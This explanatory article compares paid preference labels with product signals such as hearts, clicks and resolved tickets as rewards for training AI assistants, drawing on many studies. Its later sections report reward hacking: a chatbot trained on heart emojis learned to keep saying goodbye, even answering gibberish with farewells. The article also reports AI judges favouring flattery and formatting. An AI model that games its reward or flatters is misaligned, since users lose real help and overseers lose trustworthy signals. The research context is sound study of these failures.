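# Paid preference labels or business signals as the source of reward: cost, noise and what each reveals about users

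## Two ways to find out what users want

Developers train AI assistants partly by reward. Each answer the assistant writes gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. The scores must be based on some record of what people want. A company that runs a customer-service assistant can get that record by paying people to mark the better of two answers to the same question. Or it can use what its customers do after reading an answer. Some say thanks, some rephrase the question, some demand a human, and many leave.

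Companies already train on what customers do. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom, which sells businesses a customer-service assistant called Fin, trained Fin's model on whether conversations ended with the problem solved. Fin was then handling more than two million conversations a week. According to Doyle's *AI model training and fine-tuning*, the training text comes from Fin's own conversations, with names and other identifiers removed, and Intercom's business clients can opt out.

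A *preference label* is a judgement by someone who was asked or paid to say which of two or more outputs is better, or how good a single output is. A *business signal* is feedback that a product gathers in normal use, such as a click, a copy, an emoji reaction, a purchase or a return visit.

### From feedback to reward

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with a language model that can already follow instructions and then proceeds in two stages.

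In the first stage, developers train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. They normally build it by adding to a language model a small output layer that converts the model's internal representation of the text into that score (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They then adjust the reward model until its scores agree with the collected feedback as closely as possible.

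In the second stage the reward model stands in for the people. The *policy*, meaning the model that the developers want to improve, writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

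where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer that the policy $\pi$ writes, $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score from a reward model with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers. The subtracted term is a leash. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy as it stood before this training, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy's answer probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs. Without a leash the policy can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly and that no person would like.

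During training, the policy generates huge numbers of answers that nobody has judged, so developers use a reward model to score them immediately.

A product with enough traffic can use its users' reactions directly as the reward, without a reward model. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer either accepts or ignores by typing on. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$ on average, so the policy does best by showing one only when $p$ is above 25%. But every update needs fresh reactions to the latest version of the policy. With over 400 million requests a day, Cursor took one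 and a half to two hours to release each version and collect its data.

### Learning from pairs and from single answers

How developers fit a reward model depends on whether the feedback compares answers. Annotators usually do compare: they see a prompt with two answers and pick one. The standard way to learn from their picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It gives each answer a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks an answer is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is $e$ raised to the power of the answer's score, this becomes

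$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to the prompt $x$, the left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5; a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training then minimises, over all the labelled pairs, the loss

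$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

with $y_c$ the answer that the judge chose, $y_r$ the one that the judge rejected, and log the natural logarithm. If the chosen answer already leads by two points, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the judge's order.

The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore rank the answers to a prompt without showing that any of them is good. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that a model can still learn from the label when both answers in a pair are wrong.

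Products seldom yield pairs. A customer reads one answer and reacts to it or doesn't, and Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, point out that collecting comparisons would mean making users do the comparing. What a product can record easily is a yes or a no about a single answer, and for that the usual loss is cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} = -\big[f \log q + (1-f)\log(1-q)\big], \qquad q = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y)\big)$$

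The feedback $f$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and $q$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability of a yes for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If $q$ is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when $f$ is 1 and 2.30 when $f$ is 0.

$f = 0$ is hard to interpret. An annotator who rejects an answer has at least looked at and judged it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have read it, got what they needed and moved on. To tell these cases apart, we need to estimate the *propensity*, the probability that a user acts at all, whatever they thought of the answer.

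The two kinds of feedback can be used together. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three reward models for Meta's chatbot. They trained one with the yes/no loss on whether users gave an answer a heart emoji, and the other two on expert annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They then trained the policy against all three.

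Business signals can also yield preference pairs when a product already runs variants. Facebook advertisers often test several texts for one ad while keeping the image, title and audience the same. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) paired these texts and treated the one with the higher click rate as the chosen answer. They also trained a reward model on the click rates of single texts, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, the ability that matters most for training a policy.

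### Three kinds of business signal

Business signals differ mainly in how far the user meant to pass judgement. A thumbs up or a heart emoji is a deliberate reaction that is easy to interpret, but such reactions are scarce. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages received a heart. Users can also express a judgement in their written replies. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts this feedback into one positive type, praise, and four negative ones: the user rephrases the request, points out a mistake, points it out and supplies the correction, or asks for information that was missing. A person or a model has to classify the replies, though. Intercom uses a separate model to label each customer's reply as positive, negative or no feedback, according to Fin's description of its models, and any classification errors end up in the signal.

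Developers can infer what users think of an answer from what they do for their own purposes, such as copying it, asking for a new one, continuing the conversation or clicking a link. Cursor checks whether edits made by its coding model, Composer, remain in the programmer's codebase. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this feedback usually arrives in under an hour. Behaviour is plentiful, but inferences from it can be unreliable, since a user who keeps talking to a chatbot may be enjoying it or may still be stuck.

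Outcomes are the results the business ultimately cares about, such as a sale, a resolved ticket, or a customer who is still there next month. They come late. In *SalesLoop*, Zhang (2026) trained a model for a car maker on actual sales. The model ranks sales leads for staff to call rather than writing answers, but it shows what training on outcomes involves. Each round of training requires a 30-day wait, and about 1.5% of leads convert. Zhang reduces the reward for sales that took longer and for leads the model had ranked lower, so a sale on day 30 gets no reward. Jiang and colleagues say that purchases are the true goal of most ads too, but that they trained on clicks because purchases were too rare and too noisy.

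Some outcomes, such as whether a customer returns next week, depend on everything that happened to the customer this week rather than on any one answer. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are much harder to model. An *A/B test* gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Because it evaluates a whole policy, it is better suited to checking a reward than to supplying one for each answer.

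| Source | Who judges | What they judge | When | Two outputs for the same prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference label | A person asked or paid to judge, often not the one who needed the answer | Usually two answers; sometimes one, on a scale | When the developer asks | Usually |
| Deliberate reaction | The user, if they bother | One answer | Right after reading | Rarely |
| Behaviour | The developer, reading a verdict into the user's action | One answer or suggestion | Seconds to hours later | Rarely, unless the product runs variants |
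| Outcome | The customer, along with everything else that shaped the result | A conversation, a customer's whole experience or a product version | Minutes to weeks later | No; an A/B test compares versions across different users |

Some cases fall between preference labels and business signals. Lambert recounts that ChatGPT has at times shown a user two answers and asked which is better. By the definitions above, that is a preference label because someone asked, even though the judge is a real user in the middle of their work. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each prompt and record which one the user selects, so this business signal does compare outputs. At Airbnb, support staff compare pairs of answers and record which suggestions they adopt while they serve customers. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut the time between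 rounds of retraining from months to weeks. A company can therefore collect comparisons without a separate labelling project, as long as they fit into its product or its staff's routine.

### Noise and bias

All of these records contain errors, and the kind of error matters. *Noise* is error that varies from case to case and averages out as the developer gathers more data. *Bias* is error in a consistent direction, which more data does not remove.

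Preference labels are noisy partly because annotators occasionally lose focus, one of the causes of wrong labels that *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes. If lapses make an annotator mark the worse answer one time in ten, whichever answer that is, the *flip rate* is 10%. The flip rate is the probability that the recorded feedback is the opposite of the person's true preference. If three such annotators label the same pair and their lapses are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. With five annotators, this falls to 0.9%.

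Intercom's definition of a resolved conversation is an example of bias. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Under Intercom's billing rules, a frustrated customer who leaves still counts, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a human. A training reward could be stricter than a billing rule. But suppose a developer rewarded this count, and the assistant could answer in either of two styles. Out of 100 problems, the patient style solves 60, and the other 40 customers ask for a human. The curt style solves 50, ten customers ask for a human, and 40 give up and leave. The patient style would be credited with 60 resolutions and the curt style with 90. The developer would wrongly rank the curt style higher, and collecting more conversations would only increase their confidence in that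 ranking.

Fin reports that its current answer model, Apex 2.0, gets 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than the previous version. A resolution is confirmed only when the customer says that the answer helped. This removes the bias from counting customers who leave silently as resolved, but it also misses those who were helped and didn't say so.

Paid labels and business signals are both noisy and biased. Annotators tend to favour long answers and flattering ones, as Lambert notes, and hiring more annotators with the same taste won't correct this. Sales records are biased too. Zhang points out that a lead converts partly because the buyer was keen and partly because a salesperson spent time on it, so a model trained on past sales learns a mixture of the two. Business signals are also noisy, so Jackson and colleagues need large batches of user reactions before they see any progress. Collecting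 cheap data in bulk reduces noise but not bias, so the developer also needs some outside check on what the data means.

### Three positions

Developers who pay for preference labels control how the data is collected. They choose the prompts, write the instructions and get a comparison on every item. The drawbacks are that the labels are expensive and the judges are usually not the users.

Those who prefer business signals start from that last point. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators who follow written guidelines do not share the goals and circumstances of the people who use a chatbot. On this view, a careful label can still miss what users want, and a heart emoji, though a crude signal, is useful because it comes from a real user.

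The compromise is to gather cheap signals in bulk and correct them with a few labels. Pan and colleagues use a small set of *clean labels*, carefully checked judgements that are treated as correct, to estimate how often the cheap feedback is wrong and in which direction. (They call all such errors "noise", including those that lean one way.) They want clean labels because, they say, error rates that differ from case to case generally can't be worked out from the flawed feedback alone. If that is right, even a company with millions of customers has to pay for some judgements. The correction can be no better than those judgements, so if the people who check the labels favour long or flattering answers, the corrected reward will too.

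## The case for paying people to compare outputs

If one customer in fifty thousand makes a dangerous request, a company that learns only from its customers collects almost no feedback on how its assistant handles such requests, and what little it collects arrives after the assistant has answered. A developer who pays for preference labels can write or search for these requests and have annotators judge the answers before release. For example, in *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) put 14,000 prompts from a safety dataset to their model, set aside the refusals, and had GPT-4 check the remaining answers for harm. They found about 1,000 harmful answers and paired each one with a harmless rewrite for training. People can do the checking that GPT-4 did there. Han and colleagues still left safety to expert annotators when they trained Meta's chatbot on heart emojis.

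Annotators also compare two answers to the same prompt, so the difficulty of the question and the annotator's patience are the same for both, and the verdict mostly reflects the answers. A user's thumbs up depends partly on the answer and partly on how hard the question was and how patient the user felt. The comparison task is also manageable because, as Lambert points out, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

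A developer that pays people to compare outputs can write the criteria they use. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published NVIDIA's guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, along with 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. The annotators rank answers by overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity, and use length only to break ties. They may check facts with a search engine but may not use a language model. Science questions go to people with a relevant degree, and coding questions to people who have worked as software engineers.

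A developer who pays for comparisons can also collect several judgments of the same pair, while a customer has a problem once and reacts to it once. Three to five annotators judged each of NVIDIA's pairs on a six-step scale. The researchers kept the three scores closest together and discarded the pair if even those were too far apart.

### Six weeks with a vendor

Most developers buy labels from a company that recruits and manages annotators. Lambert describes a typical contract, which runs for about six weeks.

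The developer and the vendor first agree on long written instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. The developer may have to book annotators for maths or code weeks ahead. It also needs its training and evaluation software ready before the first delivery, so it can report problems with the data to the vendor while there is still time to fix them.

Annotators compare answers, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Some developers use an even number of points, which forces a choice. With either scale, developers usually reduce the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training the reward model.

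The vendor delivers the labels in weekly batches. The developer uses the first few to find out where annotators have misread the instructions, and the vendor corrects them. The developer throws away more of the labels in these batches than in later ones. By week four or five, the new labels should be visibly improving the model.

The answers that annotators compare should come from the model in training or a close relative of it. Models differ in how they answer, and a reward model is most reliable on answers like those in the comparisons it was trained on. So as training changes the policy, the developer collects new comparisons using the latest version. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 such stages. If training still isn't working in the last weeks of a labeling contract, the team has to use up the contract anyway, and its annotators compare answers from a model that the team doesn't trust.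 Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that were never used for a final model. Buyers of ready-made data avoid the scheduling, but the answers don't come from their own model. Those in NVIDIA's dataset came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024.

### How often annotators agree

Percentages of agreement look better than they are, because two people who toss coins between answers A and B will agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

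$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. If annotators agree on 75% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for larger groups, and weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

When people compare responses to open-ended requests, they usually agree on which is better 60% to 80% of the time. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found a rate near the bottom of that range, *TaP* (2025) found one near the top, and *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) found one in between. Even in *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on professional work, judges from the relevant occupation disagreed 29% of the time, despite spending over an hour on the average comparison.

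Much of the disagreement between annotators is about whether one output is better at all. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of conflicts were between one annotator who called a tie and another who picked a winner. Agreement was lower in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), where annotators judged replies within a conversation, and almost complete in *MKA* (2026), where raters checked professional documents against specific facts, such as whether a computed value was right.

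| Source | Task | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues (2023) | Compare answers to general instructions | 500 pairs; one annotator against the majority of three others | 62.7% |
| Bansal and colleagues (2024) | Compare summaries of Reddit posts; compare answers to everyday requests | Part of a set of 2,000 comparisons, two annotators each | 69%; 70.1% |
| *TaP* | Compare answers from two models | 300 pairs | Nearly 80% |
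| *GDPval* | Experts compare professional work | 220 tasks | 71% |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | Compare answers, ties allowed | 120 pairs, five annotators | Alpha 0.47; mean kappa 0.68 where both pick a side |
| *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* | Judge replies in a conversation | Five annotators per turn | Kappa 0.33; all five agree on about 25% |
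| *MKA* | Pass or fail on factual criteria | Three raters | 99.8% |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Compare answers under detailed guidelines | 40,476 pairs, after filtering | Weighted kappa 0.89 |

NVIDIA's researchers calculated the 0.89 after removing outlying scores and contested pairs, so it measures agreement among the labels they kept, not how often people agreed initially. For an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control and the removal of all but the three closest annotations.

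The rate at which two annotators agree gives a rough estimate of their flip rate, which is how often each one picks the worse answer. Suppose one answer in each pair is truly better, and annotators err independently with the same flip rate $\varepsilon$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$. Agreement of 70% then implies a flip rate of about 18%, and at that rate the majority of three annotators is still wrong 9% of the time.

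Treating disagreement as error assumes that one answer is better. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on research showing that annotators also disagree because a request is ambiguous or because they hold different values. In those cases, a majority vote records the more common preference, and a developer who drops contested pairs loses the evidence of disagreement.

### The same question, asked another way

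In 2023 Bansal and colleagues showed that annotators' preferences depend on how they are asked for them. The researchers collected ratings of single answers from 1 to 7 and, independently, comparisons of the same answers in pairs. When they turned the ratings into comparisons, so that a 5 beat a 4, the results disagreed with the direct comparisons on 59% of 500 pairs. Usually one format gave a tie and the other a winner, but in 14% of all pairs, or a third of those in which both formats produced a winner, the winner changed. Some of this was ordinary disagreement between people, but the format also contributed. In one case the annotators who compared answers liked a dense one and found its rival dull, while those who rated them marked the dense one down.

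The evaluation format also affected which training method looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained version won 45.1% of the time and the ratings-trained version 39.2%, against 33.9% with no reward model. When people rated the answers instead, the two versions scored almost the same. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may partly be measuring preferences that the format itself brings out.

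People are also inconsistent when they answer the same question twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers should be wary of training on slight preferences, which the researchers left out.

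*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels record no preference. In one dataset, an annotator scored the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another, an annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The less consistent half of the annotators scored harm 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, which suggests that their errors are bias rather than noise.

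Part of that link may be mechanical, since an annotator who gives every harmful prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Both datasets also used scores rather than comparisons, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their evidence is strongest against scoring single items on questions of value.

### Length, formatting and flattery

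The evidence that annotators favour long answers is mixed. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests speech assistants, reports a 12.9% bias towards longer responses among human judges. Bansal and colleagues found no such bias in 2023, but they capped answers at 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left little room for padding.

Formatting is harder to interpret, because a list can make an answer easier to use. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a popular training set. When only one answer had list-style formatting, that answer won 65.5% of the time. The paper describes these as human choices, but according to Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, the training set also includes labels from language models. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) held the content constant and varied only the markdown (headings, bold type and bullets). Two annotators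 chose the formatted version 57% of the time on 30 pairs, which is too few to rule out chance.

A reward model can amplify even a mild human preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these five features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with a trained reward model's choices (+0.36).

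Their result on flattery favours paid annotators. People chose the flattering version only about half the time, so they showed no preference for it, but the flattery was aimed at somebody else. Lambert relays a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of rewarding flattery. If people are less swayed by flattery aimed at someone else, a hired judge has an advantage over the user whose opinion the assistant has just praised.

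Good guidelines may also help. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that annotators' written reasons cited substance in 90.1% of cases, style in 5.9% and flattery or similar factors in 1.4%. This is weak evidence, because the annotators knew what they were supposed to care about, and people don't always notice what sways them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and AI judges.

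### Judges with no stake in the answer

The main objection to paid labels is that annotators follow rules they didn't write, judge answers to questions they didn't ask, and aren't affected by the answers. NVIDIA's data contains signs of this. Annotators from one vendor, Scale AI, mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from another, Translated, hedged more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained annotators differently, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier.

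Users often can't judge the accuracy of what they most need to know. NVIDIA's guidelines give the example of someone who asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but says England won. The person asking doesn't know the result, so they might thank the assistant for either answer. An annotator can look it up, and the guidelines make clear that the wrong winner is the worse mistake.

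This advantage depends on the developer using it. NVIDIA told its annotators to skip requests for medical, legal and financial advice, where users are least able to spot errors and most likely to suffer from them. A developer could hire doctors and lawyers to judge those responses, but comparisons in *GDPval* took an hour each, which suggests that proper checking would be slow.

Paid judges can also have a personal interest in the question. The 87 paid judges in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they had a stake in the subject. The researchers still had two answers to every prompt.

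### AI labels as a cheaper imitation

An *AI label* is a preference judgement made by a language model instead of a person, based on the prompt, both answers and the criteria. Developers often ask the model twice, with the answers swapped, to cancel any preference for the first answer. AI labels cost a small fraction of what human labels do, and they often agree with people's labels nearly as well as people agree with each other. AI-human agreement was 60.5%, against 62.7% between humans, on Bansal and colleagues' general instructions in 2023. The equivalent figures were 66% and 71% in *GDPval*, and 96.2% and 99.8% on *MKA*'s factual criteria.

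AI judges match human verdicts best when the human annotators agree with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, an AI judge's yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.93 where all five annotators agreed, but 0.76 where no answer had a majority.

Models trained on preference labels can also copy the style of a good answer without its substance. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3.5's labels were 78% accurate on open questions but only 56% on maths and 48% on multiple choice, because it favoured detailed, well-styled answers even when they were wrong. A model trained on these labels won more comparisons, but the share of its answers that people found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. When GPT-3.5 could consult the correct answers to the maths and multiple-choice questions, its accuracy on them rose to about 80%, and training on the new labels raised the share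 of satisfactory answers by 2.08%.

Today's models are far better at maths, so that failure is dated, but the bias towards style lasted longer. Soumik tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on the 30 pairs that differed only in markdown, and four of them chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges chose flattering answers in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about half for people. Length preferences varied by model. In Soumik's tests, Llama 3.3 strongly favoured longer answers and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones, so a developer's choice of labeller affects which biases enter the labels.

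That taste then runs through the whole dataset as bias, because a single model makes the same mistake on every similar pair. Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs with known better answers. Each was right about 92% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges:

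$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the panel is equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three models averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote scored 68%. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which would count against all three models at once.

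Other work also finds that AI judges share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges passed wrong answers when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. AI labellers in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but this is poor evidence that they were right, since they may share the same errors.

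People can correct some of this by guiding the models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI labels made with both human guidance and relevant retrieved examples were closer to a set of human-verified labels than AI labels made without them, and closer than labels from unaided human annotation.

AI judges were much worse at predicting what people wanted for themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, one answer in each pair used personal details the user had shared and the other did not. A language model given those details correctly predicted 59.6% of the users' clear preferences, and AI judges chose the personalised answer far more often than the users did. A reward model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%.

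## The case for learning from what users do

When people judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, AI judges predicted their choices poorly. Hired annotators may do no better, because users know things about their own problems that outsiders don't. Han and colleagues therefore argue that developers should aim to make chatbots useful to their users, and that pleasing annotators was only a substitute for that goal.

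Jackson and colleagues make a similar case for training Composer, Cursor's coding model, on live use. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. Developers can simulate a programmer's computer closely, but simulating the programmer, who gives instructions, corrects the model and decides whether to keep its work, is much harder. Some researchers build models that imitate users, but these models introduce errors that training on real sessions avoids.

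Business signals also accumulate as a product grows. When its number of users doubles, its clicks roughly double too, whereas a developer has to buy every additional preference comparison. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* says rivals can't match the company's models without data like its billions of records of customer-service exchanges, and it calls the company's training system a flywheel that keeps producing better models. The claim is partly a sales pitch, but Fin does collect this data by running its business.

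The last advantage is that users' behaviour changes when their tastes or work change. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so the model learns from reactions to something close to its current behaviour. Jackson and colleagues also hope to tailor it to the habits of particular organisations. But a developer only gets this benefit by retraining continually, because old clicks go out of date just as old labels do. Jiang and colleagues trained Meta's ad-writing model once, on past ads, and they acknowledge that a model trained on live results would adapt better to new trends.

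### Why Meta chose the heart

Han and colleagues wanted a signal for Meta's chatbot that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They compared hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down by looking at how often users gave each reaction on their first day and whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later.

The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with one factor while others stay fixed. The odds of returning are the probability that a user returns divided by the probability that they don't. The factors held fixed included how many prompts each user wrote and how often they generated images on the first day.

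When the share of answers that users hearted was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. If half of users would otherwise return, 8% higher odds means that 51.9% do. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. Han and colleagues chose the heart because it had the strongest positive link to returning and because hearted answers tended to be encouraging.

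This link is only a correlation. People who like the chatbot from the start may both give hearts and come back, in which case training it to earn more hearts might not bring anyone back. The link is also tiny at realistic heart rates. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of answers, so a rise of ten percentage points is a hundred times the usual rate. Meta's most successful version raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts cause people to return, the regression implies that an increase of this size would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

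### Predicting hearts

The researchers trained the reward model on a million conversations. They raised the share of hearted answers to 10%, because the natural rate would have yielded only about a thousand. The reward model took as input up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the latest prompt and the answer, and estimated the probability of a heart.

In a test on 5,000 later conversations, the reward model scored an answer with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. But the two answers usually came from different conversations. A reward model could therefore do quite well by recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts, such as chats with an AI companion, without being able to tell which of two answers to the same prompt was better.

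Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model could learn to compare answers from feedback on single answers. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair, and marked it yes if the annotator had chosen it and no if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. This is encouraging, but an annotator had judged every answer in that dataset, while most of the chatbot's answers without hearts had not been judged by anyone.

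Their strongest evidence comes from ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had already tested on users. The researchers had the reward model score each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's live A/B tests. Before releasing a version, a developer with such a reward model can tell whether users will like it less. However, Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, so none had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

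### Three versions and a million prompts each

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on the helpfulness reward and 0.3 on the safety reward, both learned from expert annotators. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts. During training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score.

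| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to a version and collected at least a million prompts for each. At the reported rates, a million prompts would bring about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two versions were equal, was 0.034 for the moderate version and about 4 in a billion for the aggressive one.

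Those calculations treat every prompt as an independent trial, but Meta randomised users, and an affectionate user may give hearts repeatedly. If results cluster by user, the true uncertainty is larger than calculated. An increase of just 17% in the variance would raise the moderate result's p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. The variance would have to be nine times as large to do the same to the aggressive result. The 28% rise is therefore probably real, while the 9.7% rise is in doubt.

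### A model that kept saying goodbye

As Meta gave hearts more weight, the answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes penalized proper refusals. Han and colleagues therefore regard it as a guide to tone and recommend using it only alongside other checks.

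Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary. The gaps between scores are easier to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, and the moderate version's gap of 0.07 gives about 52%. So users got more of what they gave hearts to, with a modest loss of helpfulness by the annotators' standards. Someone who distrusts those standards might not count it as a loss. The live test can't settle this, because they report only its effect on hearts.

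The policy's habit of saying goodbye more often, whether or not the user was leaving, is harder to defend. It learned this because people often give a heart as they leave, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as the average message to receive one. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version replied with repeated goodbyes. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

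This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. The data was accurate, since users did give hearts to farewells. But they were usually responding to a good conversation and only gave the heart when it ended, so more data of the same kind would have confirmed the mistake. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a farewell is rewarded only when the user is ready to go, but they left this for future work.

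### Longer chats and returning users

A different business signal would have penalized the same goodbyes. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes reward models trained on whether users kept talking on Chai, an app where people talk to invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. The simplest version counted an answer as a success if the user replied and as a failure if it was the last in the conversation. Even a perfect farewell counts as a failure under this rule, because every conversation ends.

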